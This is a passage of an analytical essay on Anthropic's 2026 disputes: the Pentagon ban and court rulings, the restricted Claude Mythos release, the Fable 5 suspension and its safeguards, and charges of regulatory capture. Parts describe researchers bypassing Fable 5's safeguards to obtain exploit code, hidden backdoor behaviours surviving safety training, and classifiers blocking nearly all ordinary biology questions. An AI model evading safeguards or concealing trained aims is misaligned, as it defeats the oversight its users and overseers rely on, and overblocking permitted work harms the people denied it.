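| What that party might do, besides sabotage | "Otherwise subvert" a system | "Otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Did the government retaliate for Anthropic's speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | Designation struck down, 27 August | Designation upheld 2–1, 25 September |

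On 26 March, Judge Lin suspended the president's order, Hegseth's boycott and the first designation. In August she ruled that all three were illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. The Pentagon had accepted the same two restrictions for two years while giving Anthropic a high security clearance, and there was no record of anyone calling the company a risk until the argument became public. She also found that the government had given Anthropic no chance to respond before acting. Anthropic lost its separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

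The appeals court in Washington never suspended the second designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges refused to do so in April because they did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during an active military conflict. In September they held that a company can "manipulate" a product without meaning any harm. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority attributed the ban to a failed contract negotiation, since the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's safety advocacy for years.

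Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now designate as a supply-chain risk any contractor that enforced restrictions it disliked, even lawful ones applied in good faith. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* gives the everyday example of a software company that becomes such a risk because it can cut off customers who don't pay.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and can stop contractors from using it in defence work, but the ruling doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the government.

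### The rush to download Claude

Consumers responded within a day. Mobile Marketing Reads' *Claude climbs to No. 1 on App Store* tracks Claude's rank among US iPhone apps using data from Sensor Tower, an app analytics company. Claude ranked 131st at the end of January, was in the top 20 for much of February, and rose from sixth in the middle of the last week to first on Saturday 28 February. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that by Monday it was also the most popular app across all American phones, although EMARKETER's *Claude surges past ChatGPT on iOS* found ChatGPT still ahead on Android around that time.

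OpenAI had announced its own deal with the Pentagon that Friday, which angered many people. Sensor Tower reports that American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% from Friday to Saturday. From 28 February to 3 March, uninstalls averaged three times their level over the previous 30 days. One-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store rose 775% on the Saturday. These percentages don't measure how many people left, and a small share of ChatGPT's very large audience could account for all of them.

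Quartz wrote in mid-April that the Claude app had "briefly" led Apple's charts. Sensor Tower's uninstall figures cover only the first four days, and uninstalls were still rising on the fourth.

The new users may have stayed longer. Anthropic told EMARKETER that it had over 60% more free users than in January and that paid subscriptions had more than doubled during the year. Quartz gave the same figure for subscriptions in April, so the gain lasted unless Quartz was repeating the earlier number. But both comparisons begin before the dispute became front-page news, and Anthropic's Super Bowl commercials also ran in February, so the dispute can't have caused all of the growth.

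### The revenue at risk

Anthropic stood to lose far more than its $200 million agreement. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* reports that the company's finance chief, Krishna Rao, told the court the government's actions could cut 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". He expected the company to lose at least half, and possibly all, of its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic about the ban, and one partner switched to a rival's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration.

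New subscribers could hardly have made up for this. At $20 a month, a common price for a chatbot, more than eight million extra subscribers would have to stay for a full year to bring in $2 billion.

The feared losses mostly didn't show up in Anthropic's results. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Nears $20 Billion Revenue Run Rate Amid Pentagon Feud* (2026) reports that annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, had passed $19 billion by 3 March, up from about $14 billion a few weeks earlier. It exceeded $30 billion in April. Most of the first increase came before the ban, so neither the dispute nor the downloads explain it.

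The appeals court cited Anthropic's soaring valuation in doubting that the designation had done much harm. Judge Lin had already answered this argument. Her injunction had stopped the widest measures after a month, so the company's later success didn't show how much harm they would have done had they continued. As a witness for Anthropic, which was seeking the injunction, Rao had good reason to stress the danger, but his estimate was for a boycott that never took full effect.

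### What the rivals did

OpenAI agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks within hours of the ban. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, puts the deal at up to $200 million. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns and had secured the protections Anthropic wanted. However, Axios reports that critics complained the agreement left room for surveillance of Americans.

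OpenAI later published additional contract language stating that its systems would not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control, and that the Pentagon would not use them for "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information. The first limit would change if the government changed its policy on human control, and the second permits monitoring that has some constraint. Anthropic wanted limits that would hold even where the law allowed more.

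In a memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's protections as "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge, but his criticism raises the question of why the Pentagon would accept OpenAI's limits after rejecting Anthropic's. OpenAI's limits may have been weaker, as their wording suggests, or the Pentagon may have been willing to accept from a friendlier company roughly what it had refused to Anthropic. Michael's email of 4 March lends some support to the second explanation, because it suggests that the Pentagon's and Anthropic's drafts were fairly similar.

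Google and xAI also already had Pentagon contracts, and Hegseth's order on "any lawful use" applied to their future ones. He told Amodei that the other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns, though this is only his account of their position. If it is accurate, Google and xAI agreed to terms that Anthropic refused.

Employees of Anthropic's rivals supported it more openly. In Washington, OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities. In California, 38 employees of major AI companies argued that the punishment would discourage experts from discussing how AI could go catastrophically wrong. Several technology trade associations also backed Anthropic, but in the California case such groups mainly worried that the government could do the same to their own members without warning, a concern a company could share even if it accepted every use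 the Pentagon wants.

OpenAI mainly undercut Anthropic, then copied a little of its position. It took the work within hours, as one would expect in a race to the bottom. After the criticism, it published promises on the same two subjects, as Amodei would expect from a company that doesn't want to look like the irresponsible one. But it copied only the part the public could read. Nobody outside a classified network can check how the Pentagon uses a model there, and Anthropic couldn't when the Pentagon was using Claude.

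The Washington ruling may also discourage rivals from adopting Anthropic's two restrictions. A company that did so would now risk the same designation, and a court has held that good intentions are not a defence.

### Who should decide what is lawful

Amodei accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. The Pentagon objected that his exceptions took some of those decisions away from it. Its spokesman Sean Parnell, quoted by Common Dreams, said the department would not let any company "dictate the terms" of its operations. Voters can replace a president and Congress can tighten surveillance law, but neither has any say in Anthropic's usage policy.

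This objection grows stronger as the race to the top succeeds. If one company refuses, the Pentagon can go to another. But if every frontier company copied the refusal, a few executives would have set national policy on surveillance and weapons, even if their rules were wise.

The Pentagon also had practical worries. Michael said that at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, though Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

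The government's last argument was that Anthropic might secretly train a model to follow the company's moral views, whatever the contract allowed. Judge Lin found little to support this. Anthropic can't reach or change a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new model before it is installed. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model.

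Still, the fear wasn't absurd. Hubinger and colleagues had shown in 2024 that hidden behaviours can survive safety training, so testing might miss one. Three months after the ban, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with secret limits on AI development work. The limits targeted people building AI models, not soldiers, but they could reasonably have made a suspicious buyer more suspicious. By November, supporters of the ban were also using Anthropic's candour against it. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) describes a brief that cited the company's own warnings about the dangers of frontier models.

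These are good reasons for the Pentagon to choose another supplier. Judge Lin said it was free to do so, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to make the switch easy. But they don't justify forbidding an aircraft manufacturer to use Claude in its accounts department. Lawfare took a similar view at the time, acknowledging that Claude posed real reliability problems as a supplier but concluding that Hegseth had gone beyond what the law allowed.

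The appeal to elected officials also does not fully answer Amodei's objection on surveillance. He argued that Congress wrote the existing rules before AI could assemble scattered records on a massive scale. Under "any lawful use", the Pentagon could assemble them without any new decision by elected lawmakers. A law would settle the matter better than a contract, but the Pentagon was asking Anthropic to remove its limits before Congress had passed one.

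### What the refusal showed about Anthropic

Anthropic's refusal was a more convincing costly signal than most of its promises because Hegseth had spelled out the punishment two days before Amodei refused. Nobody could have been sure then that a judge would suspend the worst of it or that Claude would top the app charts.

A calculation with invented probabilities shows how much an observer should learn from the refusal. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that Anthropic's leaders are committed to these limits and that they care only about money. Committed leaders would refuse 90% of the time, and purely commercial ones 30% of the time. After the refusal, the probability that they are committed is

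0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%

If leaders focused on revenue had expected enough public approval to make refusing attractive 60% of the time, the answer would be only 60%. The first figure seems closer to the truth, because a company trying to maximise revenue would not have counted on gaining several million subscribers to offset billions in lost revenue.

Anthropic had one strong commercial reason to refuse. Its employees are hard to replace, and some of them publicly praised Amodei's stand. Some might have left if he had given in, so the refusal may reflect the staff's values as much as his own. This is still the mechanism Amodei describes, in which people with scarce skills reward a company for its principles.

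The commitment was also narrow. Anthropic had refused two uses of Claude, and people who admired it for rejecting all military work had misunderstood. It remained willing to sell Claude for offensive hacking and intelligence work, and it was still exchanging drafts with the Pentagon after the ban.

The dispute is little evidence of whether Claude is aligned, because it was about what people may ask a model to do rather than how the model behaves whatever they ask. If a company whose model secretly had aims of its own would be just as likely to refuse the Pentagon as one whose model didn't, the refusal shouldn't change an observer's estimate of whether the model is aligned. Amodei's argument about weapons even depended on the claim that no frontier model, including Claude, was reliable enough for the job.

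The refusal could affect alignment indirectly if it attracted researchers who then worked on alignment, or if it convinced outsiders that Anthropic would also accept losses for safety work they can't see. That second conclusion is risky because Anthropic's refusal to give in to Hegseth was public, while hardly anyone would notice if the company cut short a search for concealed aims in its models.

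### The promise dropped in the same week

Anthropic's rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the promise to pause, took effect on 24 February, the day Hegseth delivered his ultimatum. No good evidence links the two events.

Hegseth's demand drew much more public attention than Anthropic's lost promise. The demand had a deadline, a famous opponent and two forbidden uses that were easy to understand, and millions of people heard about it. The promise was part of a long policy document, and its loss mostly upset people who already followed AI safety. Max Tegmark was one of the few to criticise it in the general press. He told Axios that Anthropic was the most striking example of a company giving in to competition because it had always talked "such a big game about safety". Claude's downloads still soared that weekend.

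The promise to pause was probably more important for catastrophic risk than the refusal to the Pentagon, since it covered every dangerous model Anthropic might build and not just two uses by one customer. Keeping it could also have required a far greater sacrifice. Refusing the Pentagon put billions of dollars at risk, but a pause lasting years could have lost Anthropic its place at the frontier. A costly signal shows commitment only up to the loss a company has agreed to risk, and in the same week Anthropic declined to promise a pause that risked the larger loss.

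## The restricted release of Claude Mythos and the price of strict safeguards

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and said it had no plans to put the model on general sale. It held the model back even though it had stopped promising to pause six weeks earlier. Two months after the announcement, Anthropic released a successor to everyone, with filters so strict that biologists could hardly use it for their work.

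### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave the model to defenders first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, that could use Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws in their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to groups that look after open-source software.

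Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Outsiders could check a few of these claims immediately, because developers had already fixed the flaws and Anthropic described them. For many others, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. The hash doesn't reveal the details to attackers, but once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the company had the details in April.

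### Caution or publicity

Amodei says Anthropic gave up much of a several-month lead by holding Mythos back. In his reply to Nathan Calvin, which thezvi reproduced, he counts the delay among the company's commercially costly decisions. thezvi accepts that the decisions on Amodei's list had real costs, but thinks other considerations forced several of them.

Sam Altman called the restricted release "clearly incredible marketing" and compared it to building a bomb and then selling people a shelter for $100 million, according to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026). He also suggested that some people in the industry use safety to justify keeping AI in fewer hands, and said OpenAI would lean towards broader releases.

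Anthropic was giving partners $100 million worth of free use, whereas Altman's joke had them paying that amount. But once the free use ran out, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, two and a half times what Anthropic later charged for the public version. Glasswing also introduced the model to some of the world's richest customers.

Anthropic's sales show no obvious loss from the delay. Revenue more than doubled in the second quarter of 2026, even though ordinary customers had access to a model of this class for only about three days of it. Growth then slowed in the third quarter, when the public version was on sale. Anthropic might still have sold more with an earlier release. But it was short of computing power that spring, and Deutschlandfunk, the German public broadcaster, describes the capacity it rented from SpaceX as urgently needed. The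 shortage may have limited how many more customers Anthropic could serve, and therefore how much revenue it lost by waiting.

Caution and publicity are compatible, and Anthropic probably benefited from both. Altman's accusation is more serious if Anthropic exaggerated the danger. Independent tests provide some evidence about whether it did.

### What the British tests found

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), calls the model "a step up" in a field that was already improving rapidly. Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking challenges, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*.

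The institute had also built a simulated company network that an attacker could take over in 32 steps, and it estimated that a human professional would need about 20 hours to do this. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts. BeInCrypto's *Claude Mythos Cracks 73% of Expert Cyber Tasks No AI Could Solve* reports that the model completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next-best model.

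The simulation had no active defenders or security monitoring. AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once somebody had gained network access, but did not conclude that it could break into well-defended ones.

In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that it finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and a second one, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to give precise success rates, but three successes on a previously unsolved test are unlikely to be due to luck.

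By then OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was close behind. AISI had estimated in February that AI models' cyber abilities were doubling every 4.7 months, and The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that both models substantially exceeded that trend. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* says sceptics often point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests and launched without leading to a catastrophe.

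The sceptics' argument is stronger against the restriction than against the model's capability. A few weeks without a disaster are little evidence about the risk of a rare one, and many hospitals and small businesses have weakly defended networks. But if a competitor could offer something similar so soon, Anthropic's restraint gave defenders a head start of weeks or a few months at most, and Amodei seems to have overestimated the lead he gave up, at least in hacking. The tests support Anthropic's claim that the model was dangerous, but they don't support the idea that every company's defences were about to collapse.

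### The release of Fable 5

Anthropic had said in April that it wanted everyone to have models of this class once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. On 9 June it released one model under two names. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone, with new classifiers that switched requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to the weaker Opus 4.8. Users were notified when this happened. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that more than 95% of sessions had no switch.

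Outside hackers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that would disable the safeguards across a wide range of tasks, and did not find one. AISI made some progress towards one in a short test.

In the month before the launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on these safeguards by moving staff from other teams. It didn't name the teams, so outsiders can't tell whether alignment research lost anyone. Legibility bias could affect this kind of choice, because the press would report a failed filter but not a delay in searching for hidden goals in a model.

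### The 18-day suspension

Fable 5 was available for three days. On Friday 12 June, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026), the order even covered Anthropic staff who weren't US citizens. Anthropic could not reliably check every user's nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

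The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner and major investor in Anthropic. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was in contact with White House officials shortly afterwards.

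Anthropic thought the government had overreacted. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line" with what the researchers had found (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Anthropic had chosen to show her the report, so her opinion may not be representative, but anyone with access to the other models could repeat Anthropic's comparison.

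The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls entirely on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. The government withdrew the order 18 days after issuing it, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

Anthropic promised the government computing power for tests and earlier access to new models. It also trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon researchers' method more than 99% of the time but interrupted harmless programming work more often. If Anthropic was right that the method gave attackers nothing new, its customers got more interruptions and very little extra safety.

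A rival could conclude from the episode that it should restrict a dangerous model before the government does. It could also conclude that it should say less about the danger, because Anthropic had spent two months telling officials how powerful these models were and then suffered when one safeguard failed in a small way. A race to the top needs companies to restrict dangerous models themselves while remaining open about the danger.

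### Whether rivals followed

OpenAI later did something similar to what Altman had mocked. In September 2026, it said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework. It released Astra widely but gave only a small group of testers its full cyber functions, much as Anthropic had done with Fable and Mythos. At the end of the month, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon with restricted initial access, according to Business Today.

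OpenAI had its own reasons to restrict its model, although the sequence looks like imitation. Its framework had restricted the release of high-risk models since 2023, so it would have called for restrictions on a model this capable even without Mythos. AISI's results also suggest that the companies' models were reaching the same level of danger at about the same time.

Government pressure is easier to document. The German broadcaster DW reports that OpenAI also received a request to limit GPT-5.6, the model before Astra, to vetted partners. After seeing Anthropic lose its best product for 18 days, any company would have had good reason to consult Washington before a launch.

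Anthropic may still have made restricted release easier for other companies to adopt. It showed that a company could limit its best model to selected customers and keep growing, which would have helped anyone arguing for restricted release inside OpenAI or Google. But without accounts from people at those companies, this is speculation. The evidence of imitation would be stronger if a rival had restricted a model that its own rules allowed it to release and that no government had asked it to limit. OpenAI's case doesn't meet that standard, and Google's reasons are less clear.

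There is better evidence of cooperation on a narrower problem, rating the severity of jailbreaks. After the suspension, Anthropic began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon method would score low on at least the first criterion. Such a scale would give governments a better basis for deciding when to act, and would help every developer, including those that never withheld a model.

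### Why rare dangers produce many false alarms

The classifiers on Fable 5 annoyed customers mainly because dangerous requests are so rare that most of what even a very accurate filter blocks will be harmless.

Suppose customers send 100 million requests about biology, and 1,000 of them come from people who want to cause harm. A classifier that misses 1% of the dangerous requests stops 990 of them. If it also wrongly stops 1% of the harmless requests, that adds 999,990 false alarms. The share of blocked requests that are dangerous is then

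990 / (990 + 999,990) ≈ 0.1%

so about 999 of every 1,000 blocked requests are harmless.

The company may decide that ten missed requests are too many and make the classifier block anything slightly doubtful. Assume this cuts the miss rate to 0.1% but raises the share of harmless requests it blocks to 5%.

| | Looser setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests missed | 10 | 1 |
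| Harmless requests blocked | About 1 million | About 5 million |
| Share of blocked requests that are dangerous | 0.1% | 0.02% |

The stricter setting stops nine more dangerous requests but causes 4 million more false alarms, or about 440,000 for each extra dangerous request stopped. If a false alarm wastes a dollar of somebody's time, stopping each of those requests costs $440,000. That is worth paying if one such request in a thousand would lead to a $10 billion disaster, because the expected damage is $10 million per request. If the chance is one in a million, the expected damage is only $10,000 and the stricter setting isn't worth it.

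Nobody knows the true chance, so careful people can disagree about where to set the filter. But commercial pressure mostly favours the looser setting, because paying customers notice false alarms, and most of the people a filter protects from a biological weapon aren't customers and will never know that it did.

Anthropic made each false alarm less disruptive by passing the request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. Its classifiers also deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin" and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

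### Biologists and the blocked model

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) admits that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, including everyday questions about symptoms and test results. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a swift backlash from AI researchers over the rerouted questions.

Harmless and dangerous research can look the same. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the germ it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from studying snake venom. Somebody planning a weapon could describe the work as medicine. A classifier given only the request can't easily distinguish the two, however strictly it is set.

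Amodei lists the biology filters among Anthropic's costly decisions, and they did cost the company something compared with an unfiltered release. But the realistic alternative was to develop a more precise classifier first, which Anthropic says would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. It wanted to release the model as soon as it safely could, and the broad filter let it start selling to programmers and lawyers in June at the expense of biologists. That choice was partly commercial, though it may well have been right for most customers.

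By 7 August Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's rules, and in its own tests the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Most of the gain went to patients, students and doctors. Fable 5 still wouldn't help with virology, toxicology or molecular design, which made it unsuitable for professional research.

Meanwhile, Anthropic was using its restricted models for its own biology research. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* presents results from its Mythos and Opus models while acknowledging that life science research was "currently blocked" in its most capable model. A company can reasonably trust its own scientists more than outsiders, but researchers elsewhere couldn't buy a tool that a potential competitor was using.

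Verified access is better than a single setting for everyone, because a biologist who has proved her identity and purpose no longer has to get past a filter meant for anonymous users. Anthropic developed its verified access programme with the US government, and the first participants had joined by September. They use Claude Mythos 5.1 with looser biology safeguards. Only American organisations could get the model at that stage, so most of the world's biologists still had no access.

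Outsiders also know less about the danger in biology than in hacking. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique on LessWrong, criticizes Anthropic for disclosing no independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks, although it had let third parties review other risks. Anthropic says its tests show that Fable 5 could significantly help a malicious user. If so, the strict filters are justified, but the biologists affected by them have to rely on Anthropic's own assessment.

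Anthropic loosened the cyber filters too. *Made with Fable 5.1* says programmers could expect about 60% fewer interruptions than with the previous safeguards. Part of that drop came from Anthropic now allowing the public model to look for software flaws, though not to write code that exploits them, so the figure doesn't measure improvement in the classifier alone.

### Thirty days of customer data

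Fable 5's 30-day data retention rule, which overrode some customers' contracts, probably lost Anthropic more goodwill among businesses than any other rule. Anthropic wanted the records because some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as rewording a forbidden question hundreds of times until one version gets through.

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5 as a result. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of AI reasoning, wouldn't run its verified tests on the model because that would have exposed its secret questions. Mowshowitz partly blames the rule for the weaker third quarter and notes that Anthropic discusses the problem in its prospectus.

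Anthropic had warned in its August risk report that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business if rivals didn't do the same. Rivals didn't, and OpenAI publicly reaffirmed that approved business customers could use its most capable models without OpenAI keeping their data. A day later, news came out that Anthropic would soften its rule.

This looks like a race to the bottom, in which the company with the stricter rule gives way to a competitor advertising a looser one. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) describes the change as a retreat after pushback from businesses, but the retreat was partial. Anthropic's *Covered Models* shows that in November the 30-day rule still applied by default, even to the new Fable 5.2. Eligible businesses could avoid it temporarily while they waited for its replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

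Under the replacement, customers will keep the records on cloud storage they control, while Anthropic's software scans them for signs of misuse. By default, the customer does any human review. This partly answers Ben Thompson's complaint that only Anthropic's promise kept it from training on the data.

OpenAI announced a system called Private Safety Processing, which will also look for misuse across many requests without letting OpenAI staff read them. The two companies now say they want much the same thing, and customers' objections may have led both to a design that protects privacy better than Anthropic's original rule. It is unknown whether this design catches attackers as effectively. When the companies announced their systems, neither had explained in detail how its software would work or published an independent audit of it.

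## Safety lobbying and the charge of regulatory capture

Anthropic relaxed its data retention rule after OpenAI advertised a looser one. If a law had made both companies keep the same records, customers would have had less reason to leave Anthropic. A company known for safety therefore has a reason to lobby for regulation, because a law also binds rivals that don't follow its example. Critics in the Trump administration and at Meta have accused Anthropic of wanting rules in order to hurt competitors. Some safety advocates have since accused it of trying to weaken the rules.

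### How a company can profit from regulation

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit, a pattern economists call regulatory capture. One of his examples was the American aviation regulator, which had not let any new major airline into the market since its creation in 1938.

In 1983 Bruce Yandle, who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, argued that regulations tend to have two kinds of supporter. In his example, Baptists want liquor shops closed on Sundays for moral reasons, and bootleggers want the same because they can sell illegal liquor while the shops are shut. An AI company that fears a catastrophe and also competes for customers can be both, so evidence that it profits from a rule doesn't show that its fear is fake.

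Steven Salop and David Scheffman pointed out in the same year that a company can even gain from a rule that raises its own costs, provided its rivals' costs rise more. A textbook model shows how much more. Suppose a careful company and one rival sell the same product, and the price is A minus their total sales. The careful company's cost per unit is c and the rival's is k. If each picks the sales that maximise its own profit given what the other sells, the careful company earns

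((A − 2c + k)/3)²

A rule that adds x to the careful company's cost, c, and y to its rival's cost, k, changes A − 2c + k by y − 2x, so the careful company gains only if y is more than twice x. With five companies instead of two, that threshold falls to 1.25 times x. If the careful company already does what the rule requires, x is zero, and it gains from any cost the rule imposes on its rivals.

Some compliance costs don't depend on sales, and these are hardest on small firms. If lawyers, reports and auditors cost $10 million a year, a company with $500 million in annual revenue would pay 2% of that revenue. Anthropic, which had $33.2 billion in revenue in the first nine months of 2026, would pay less than 0.03% of its annual revenue.

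If Anthropic wanted rules to shut out competitors, the laws it supports should impose heavy costs on rivals, exempt few small firms and require little of Anthropic that it doesn't already do. Stigler's theory also covers industries that obtain weak rules to protect themselves from stronger ones. If that were Anthropic's aim, the laws should be hard to enforce and should stop other authorities from intervening.

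### California's SB 53

In September 2025 Anthropic became the first large AI company to endorse SB 53, a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* notes that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier attempt a year before. He signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and report critical incidents to the state within 15 days. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* adds that they must disclose risk analyses, share some internal assessments confidentially and protect whistleblowers.

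The main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Amodei (2025) says in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that Anthropic supported exempting smaller companies to protect start-ups, and had proposed an early version of the exemption. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still publish a basic report and disclose serious incidents, but few start-ups can afford to train one.

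The law wasn't expensive for Anthropic's large rivals either. Most of them already published safety frameworks, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Amodei reported that October that Anthropic was taking in revenue at a rate of $7 billion a year, which is about $1 million every 75 minutes. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that no other major AI company publicly supported the bill, and that once it passed, OpenAI said it could "live with it". OpenAI would hardly have reacted so calmly to a law that gave Anthropic a serious advantage.

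Anthropic publicly gave competition as a reason for SB 53, warning that developers could otherwise face growing incentives to cut back their safety programmes. When it later published its compliance framework, it wrote that the law would keep companies from quietly abandoning their commitments. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic openly dropped its own promise to pause. SB 53 had made very little of Anthropic's voluntary policy binding. It requires a published framework but not a pause, so dropping the promise broke no law.

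### The charges from Sacks and LeCun

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was "principally responsible" for a wave of state regulation that was hurting start-ups. Jack Clark replied that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit everyone.

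SB 53 is poor evidence for Sacks's charge, because it exempts most start-ups from its main duties and costs big rivals little. Anthropic's endorsement of it also can't have started the wave of state AI bills, because there were already about 600 in 2024, of which 100 became law (Albergotti, 2025, *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*). A draft executive order later repeated the accusation and extended it to Colorado, according to *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*. Colorado's law mainly concerns discrimination by automated systems, which has little to do with warnings about catastrophe.

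Sacks was right that Anthropic was working to keep state regulation possible. In May 2025 it lobbied Congress against a provision that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate rejected the provision 99 to 1. Amodei's objection, that the provision would block state laws without putting federal rules in their place, was reasonable whatever Anthropic stood to gain.

Amodei also argues that harming start-ups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them are Anthropic's customers. This is less convincing, because most of these customers build products with Claude, while the start-ups Anthropic might want to hold back are the few that train competing models. Those few lose most of the exemption once they pass $500 million in revenue.

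Albergotti (2025) judges in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He also quotes Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, who agrees that Anthropic's employees are sincere but thinks the company benefits from presenting safety as a problem it can solve. Both observations can be true, but they don't show whether a particular law is good.

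Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a more specific charge in November 2025. Anthropic had reported that Chinese state-backed hackers were using Claude, and a US senator responded by calling for urgent regulation. LeCun told the senator he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture". In LeCun's view, they were using dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence.

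SB 53 doesn't prevent anyone from publishing a model's weights. LeCun's argument would be stronger against a law that required developers to be able to shut down every copy of a model, because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. At the time, Meta was giving away the weights of its Llama models, so it had a commercial interest in his argument, just as Anthropic had one in SB 53.

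### Audits in Illinois and a dispute in Massachusetts

Illinois went further in 2026 with SB 315, which requires audits of frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. An audit costs more than publishing a policy, and it can reveal that a company isn't following the policy it published. The revenue threshold again exempts small firms.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS, finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. This fits the kind of capture in which an industry obtains weak rules, but legislators may also have started with existing practices simply because companies had already shown them to be workable.

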